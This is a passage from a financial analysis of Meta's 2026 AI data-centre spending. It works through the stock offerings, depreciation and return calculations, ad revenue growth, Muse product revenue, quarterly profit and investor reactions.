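On 26 October, five days after the filing, Meta launched two offerings without waiting for the new class. It offered $22.5 billion of ordinary Class A shares and $12.5 billion of preferred stock, which pays a dividend and later converts into common stock. *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Meta then raised the Class A offering to $25 billion. Meta will receive the money for the Class A shares only when it settles the sale agreements, on dates it can choose up to 19 November 2027.

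Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom told Meta they might buy up to $5 billion of the Class A shares, but did not commit to it. All three supply Meta with chips or help it develop them, so Meta would soon use some of the money to pay them. The sum is small next to Meta's budget, and a purchase by its own suppliers would be weak evidence of what other investors think.

A further programme could raise up to $60 billion from Class C shares, starting no earlier than the first quarter of 2027. Morningstar's *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026), a Dow Jones report, notes that Meta hasn't finalized the arrangement.

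Duprey objects that each new share entitles its owner to part of the profit, so total profit has to grow to keep profit per share the same. Meta was worth roughly $1.8 trillion at its share price before the October results, about $698. Selling $37.5 billion of stock at that price would add about 2 percent to the number of shares, and selling the full $97.5 billion would add 5 to 6 percent. A few months of good growth could make up for that. Raising "hundreds of billions" entirely by selling stock would reduce existing shareholders' portion of the profit much more.

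### How depreciation spreads the cost

For a rough idea of how much one year's purchases add to depreciation, suppose Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, two-thirds of it on servers that last 5.5 years and one-third on buildings that last 25. Then the yearly charge is

93.3 / 5.5 + 46.7 / 25 ≈ 17.0 + 1.9 = $18.8 billion.

Meta's whole depreciation charge in 2025, for everything it owned, was $18.6 billion. One year's purchases would therefore add about as much again.

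The example assumes how Meta's equipment divides between servers and buildings and how long each lasts, because Meta's quarterly results don't give those details, but the results do allow a partial check. Depreciation was $6.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, $2.0 billion more than a year earlier, or $8.1 billion more at an annual rate. Meta spent $92 billion over that year, so each dollar of spending added about 9 cents of yearly depreciation, compared with 13 cents in the example. Some gap is normal, because unfinished buildings aren't depreciated yet and old servers eventually become fully depreciated. The example is therefore plausible for the period after all the equipment is running.

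Depreciation only returns the original cost. Investors also want a return on their money. If that return is r, an asset that costs I and lasts n years has to bring in

I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

every year, after electricity and other running costs. The table uses a return of 10 percent before tax, and shows what happens if servers become obsolete sooner.

| Server life | Yearly depreciation on $140 billion | Yearly cash needed for a 10 percent return |
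|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | $18.8 billion | $28 billion |
| 4 years | $25.2 billion | $35 billion |
| 3 years | $33.0 billion | $43 billion |

This calculation depends most on how long servers are assumed to last, and outsiders can't check that assumption until companies start replacing their machines. Until then, assuming a longer life also makes profits look better.

Meta will make these purchases more than once. If it spent $140 billion every year on the same terms, the yearly charge would reach $94 billion after five years, more than its operating income in 2025. Its revenue would presumably grow too, but with the charge rising this much, one good year of profit would be weak evidence that Meta can earn the money back.

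Zuckerberg's worst case is that Meta builds a couple of years too early. In this example, leaving one year's purchases idle for two years would waste about $38 billion. As he argued, that loss would be painful but survivable. It would be harder to bear if two or three years' purchases were too early at once.

### What advertising has returned

Most of the money to pay for this has to come from advertising, which grows through both volume and price:

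revenue growth = (1 + growth in ads) × (1 + growth in price) − 1.

| Period | Growth in ads shown | Growth in price per ad | Growth in advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% | 9% | 22% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | 12% | 33% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% | 12% | 27% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 10% | 14% | 26% |

These are excellent numbers for a business that already sold almost $200 billion of ads a year. Changes in exchange rates account for about four percentage points of the growth in the first quarter but only one in the second.

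It is much less clear how far AI caused them. The number of people using Meta's apps each day grew by only 3 or 4 percent, so most of the extra ads went to existing users. Better recommendations could explain this, but so could placing ads where there were none before. In October 2025, Morningstar cited new advertising space on Threads and WhatsApp, alongside AI, as a reason for Meta's growth.

Ad prices are also hard to interpret. Better targeting may have raised them, but advertisers may also pay more because they compete harder for ad space when Meta adds it more slowly. In 2026, price growth picked up as growth in the number of ads slowed.

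In October 2025 Meta reported that merging 100 advertising models into a system called Lattice had raised conversions by nearly 3 percent (The Acquirer's Multiple, *Meta Platforms Q3 2025*, 2025). A conversion is a purchase or another action the advertiser wants from people who see the ad. If advertisers paid in proportion, a 3 percent increase would have been worth about $6 billion, based on Meta's 2025 ad revenue. A few such gains a year, if they last, could cover a large part of the $28 billion in the example.

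The summary doesn't include Meta's method for measuring the gain. The usual method is an experiment that runs some ads through the new merged system and the rest through the old one. This reliably compares the two systems, but it wouldn't show how much of the improvement needed new data centres and how much came from better software that would also have helped on the old machines. Lattice also came before any of the 2026 spending, so while it is good evidence that Meta's engineers can turn AI into advertising revenue, it is much weaker evidence that the company will earn back the next $140 billion.

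Costs have so far absorbed most of the extra revenue. Meta earned $39 billion more from advertising in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but its operating income, excluding two large legal charges, rose by only $8.4 billion. Some of those costs are for products that may earn money later, so these figures don't measure AI's long-run return. Nobody can observe whether Meta would have lost advertisers to its rivals without its AI systems, but if it would have, the rise in profit understates the value of the spending.

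### Users and revenue of the Muse products

Besides its models, Meta sells or gives away several products built on them. The most popular is a personal agent, also called Muse, which it launched in September. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in about six weeks, according to the October investor call (Riley, 2026, *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares*).

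This is a fast start, but people who set up an account may not use it every week, and Meta can advertise a new product to billions of people at little cost. Meta hasn't launched Muse worldwide because it takes so much computing power to run. Zuckerberg expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient over the next year.

Supporters of the spending can fairly point out that Meta has a product more people want than it can serve, so its capacity won't sit idle. But the shortage also means that each user is expensive to serve. Until that cost falls, a worldwide launch could increase Meta's losses on Muse as more people use it. The tenfold improvement is a target, and Meta needs most of it before the service makes financial sense for people who would bring in little advertising revenue.

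Meta's results don't list separate revenue for the Muse agent, Muse Code, or the Model API, through which developers pay to use Meta's models. Their sales should fall under "other revenue" from the apps, which also includes older sources such as the fees companies pay to send messages on WhatsApp. Other revenue from the apps was $1.10 billion in the third quarter, 59 percent more than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *Meta第三季度净利润98.60亿美元同比增264% 设立C类股资助AI开发* (2026). That total suggests an upper limit on what the three products earned in the quarter.

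If the whole $407 million increase came from AI products, which is unlikely, they would be earning $1.6 billion a year. The example above requires $28 billion a year after running costs. Muse Wonder came out after the quarter ended, so the quarter's results include almost none of what Meta has earned from it, and it is too early to call these products a failure. It is also too early to apply Zuckerberg's statement that the investments "are paying off" to anything except advertising.

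At a hypothetical $20 a month, 10 million subscribers would bring in $2.4 billion a year before computing costs, or about 2% of Meta's planned spending for 2026. To pay for a substantial part of the data centres through subscriptions, Meta would need closer to 100 million subscribers.

### Profit in the third quarter

Meta reported in October that its operating income had fallen 37 percent, to $12.99 billion, and its net income had risen 264 percent, to $9.86 billion, but AI had little to do with either change.

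The fall in operating income is due to a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) puts operating income without the charge at about $22.88 billion. EconoTimes' *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (2026) calculates that this would have been an 11 percent increase. The rise in net income is just as misleading, because a $15.93 billion tax charge had lowered the figure a year earlier. Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) nevertheless connects the jump in profit with confidence in Meta's AI spending.

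The effect of AI is easier to see in the other costs. Excluding the settlement, total costs rose 36 percent while revenue rose 26 percent, and Meta kept 35 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating income, down from 40 a year before. Who Reports Today's *META earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026) shows that cost of revenue, which includes much of the expense of running data centres, grew 45 percent. Research and development spending grew 32 percent, although Meta had 15 percent fewer employees than a year before. The drop of five cents in the dollar is a reasonable rough measure of what the AI build-up was costing Meta by the autumn, though not all of the extra spending was on AI, since Reality Labs also has a large research budget.

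The settlement has already reduced Meta's profit, but Meta will pay it over about a decade, and the payments could reach $18.59 billion. The negative free cash flow in the third quarter is therefore mostly due to spending on data centres, not the settlement.

### The promise that profit would rise

In January, Meta told investors that it expected operating income in 2026 to be higher than the $83.28 billion it earned in 2025, despite the extra spending. It repeated this in April and July.

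Meta's operating income for the first nine months of 2026 was $54.6 billion, including the $12.99 billion that Meta (2026) reported for the third quarter. To keep its promise, Meta needs more than $28.6 billion in operating income in the fourth quarter, which would be its best quarter of the year by nearly $6 billion.

Meta expects revenue of $73–76 billion in that quarter, so costs would have to stay below $44.4 billion at the bottom of the range or $47.4 billion at the top. Third-quarter costs were $41.7 billion, excluding the settlement. If costs rise by $4.4 billion, as they did between the same two quarters of 2025, they will be low enough only with revenue in the upper half of Meta's range.

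In July, before it agreed to the settlement, Meta expected total expenses of $165–169 billion. With the settlement added, even the lowest expenses and the highest revenue give about $82.8 billion of operating income, which is half a billion too little, so Meta would have to spend less than it planned in July.

Meta also faces a legal risk. On the day of the October results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Gerut reports that Meta plans to appeal. If Meta has to record even a small part of the penalty as an expense this year, it will almost certainly break the promise.

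Falling short of the 2025 figure would fairly count against Meta as an investment, since the company knew about the youth cases in January and warned that they might bring a material loss. It would be a poor argument against the AI spending, because Meta would probably beat that figure by several billion dollars without its $12.3 billion in legal charges. The next results will show whether Meta has beaten it, and Who Reports Today expects them around 27 January 2027.

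### How investors and analysts reacted

Investors disliked the plan from the first hint of it, and Meta's shares fell in October 2025 because the company projected higher costs for 2026. Local 10's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) attributes those costs to infrastructure and the pay of newly hired AI experts.

Analysts were steadier when the actual numbers came out. Morningstar kept its estimate of Meta's value at $850 a share in both January and April. Between April and October, the average analyst estimate of Meta's 2026 capital expenditures rose by more than $14 billion, to about $140 billion.

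Meta's shares fell again in July. *Meta postQ*, a note for S&P Global (Sharma and Kyal, 2026), attributes the fall to disappointing profit and higher AI spending. Operating income was 12.6 percent below analysts' expectations, and total expenses were 8.4 percent above them. Analysts then raised their estimates of the year's revenue by 0.3 percent and expenses by 2.5 percent, and lowered their profit estimates.

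Legal charges and severance pay were probably to blame, at least for that quarter. The 8.4 percent overshoot was about $3.3 billion. Meta's expenses included $2.4 billion of legal charges and $1.18 billion of severance pay for employees it laid off in May, which together come to slightly more than that. Some analysts may have allowed for the severance, since Meta had announced the layoffs, but the legal charges alone explain almost three-quarters of the overshoot. Sharma and Kyal also give $165–169 billion as Meta's new capital spending forecast, but that was its forecast for total expenses. An investor who relied on that figure would have thought the spending plan had grown by about $30 billion.

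Meta's shares rose in October, although its free cash flow had turned negative. Gerut reported a gain of more than 5 percent in after-hours trading, 凤凰网 3.3 percent and Riley about 2 percent. They evidently looked at different times that evening, and the gain seems to have shrunk. Revenue had exceeded expectations, and the midpoint of Meta's forecast for the next quarter was $74.5 billion, above the analysts' average of $73.65 billion. Meta had also released Muse Wonder nine days earlier.

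The difference between July and October suggests that investors will tolerate heavy spending as long as sales beat their expectations, but it doesn't show that they have worked out whether the data centres will earn back their cost. Over the 52 weeks before the October results, the share price ranged from $520 to $780. It closed at $697.52 before the announcement, 18 percent below Morningstar's $850.

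### Results that would favour each side

Ad revenue growth will be more informative than negative free cash flow in 2027, which both sides expect. On the assumptions above, the 2026 purchases need to bring in $28 billion a year after running costs, about 11 percent of the roughly $250 billion that Meta will earn from ads this year. If ad revenue keeps growing by more than 20 percent a year, and the operating margin excluding legal charges stays near 35 percent as depreciation rises, Morningstar's view that advertising can cover much of the cost will look right.

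Sceptics would have the better case if depreciation kept growing faster than revenue. In the second quarter depreciation grew 46 percent and revenue grew 28 percent. That did little harm because depreciation was still only about a tenth of revenue, but it could not continue for many years without cutting deeply into profit. It would also be a bad sign if Meta shortened the assumed life of its servers, or sold large amounts of Class C stock in a year when advertising slowed.

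Other revenue is the figure to watch for those who think Meta needs a second business. It would have to rise from $1.1 billion a quarter to perhaps $5 billion to matter to the budget, and Meta would have to launch Muse worldwide at about a tenth of its present cost. If that revenue came mainly from renting out computing power, both sides could cite it as support for their view.
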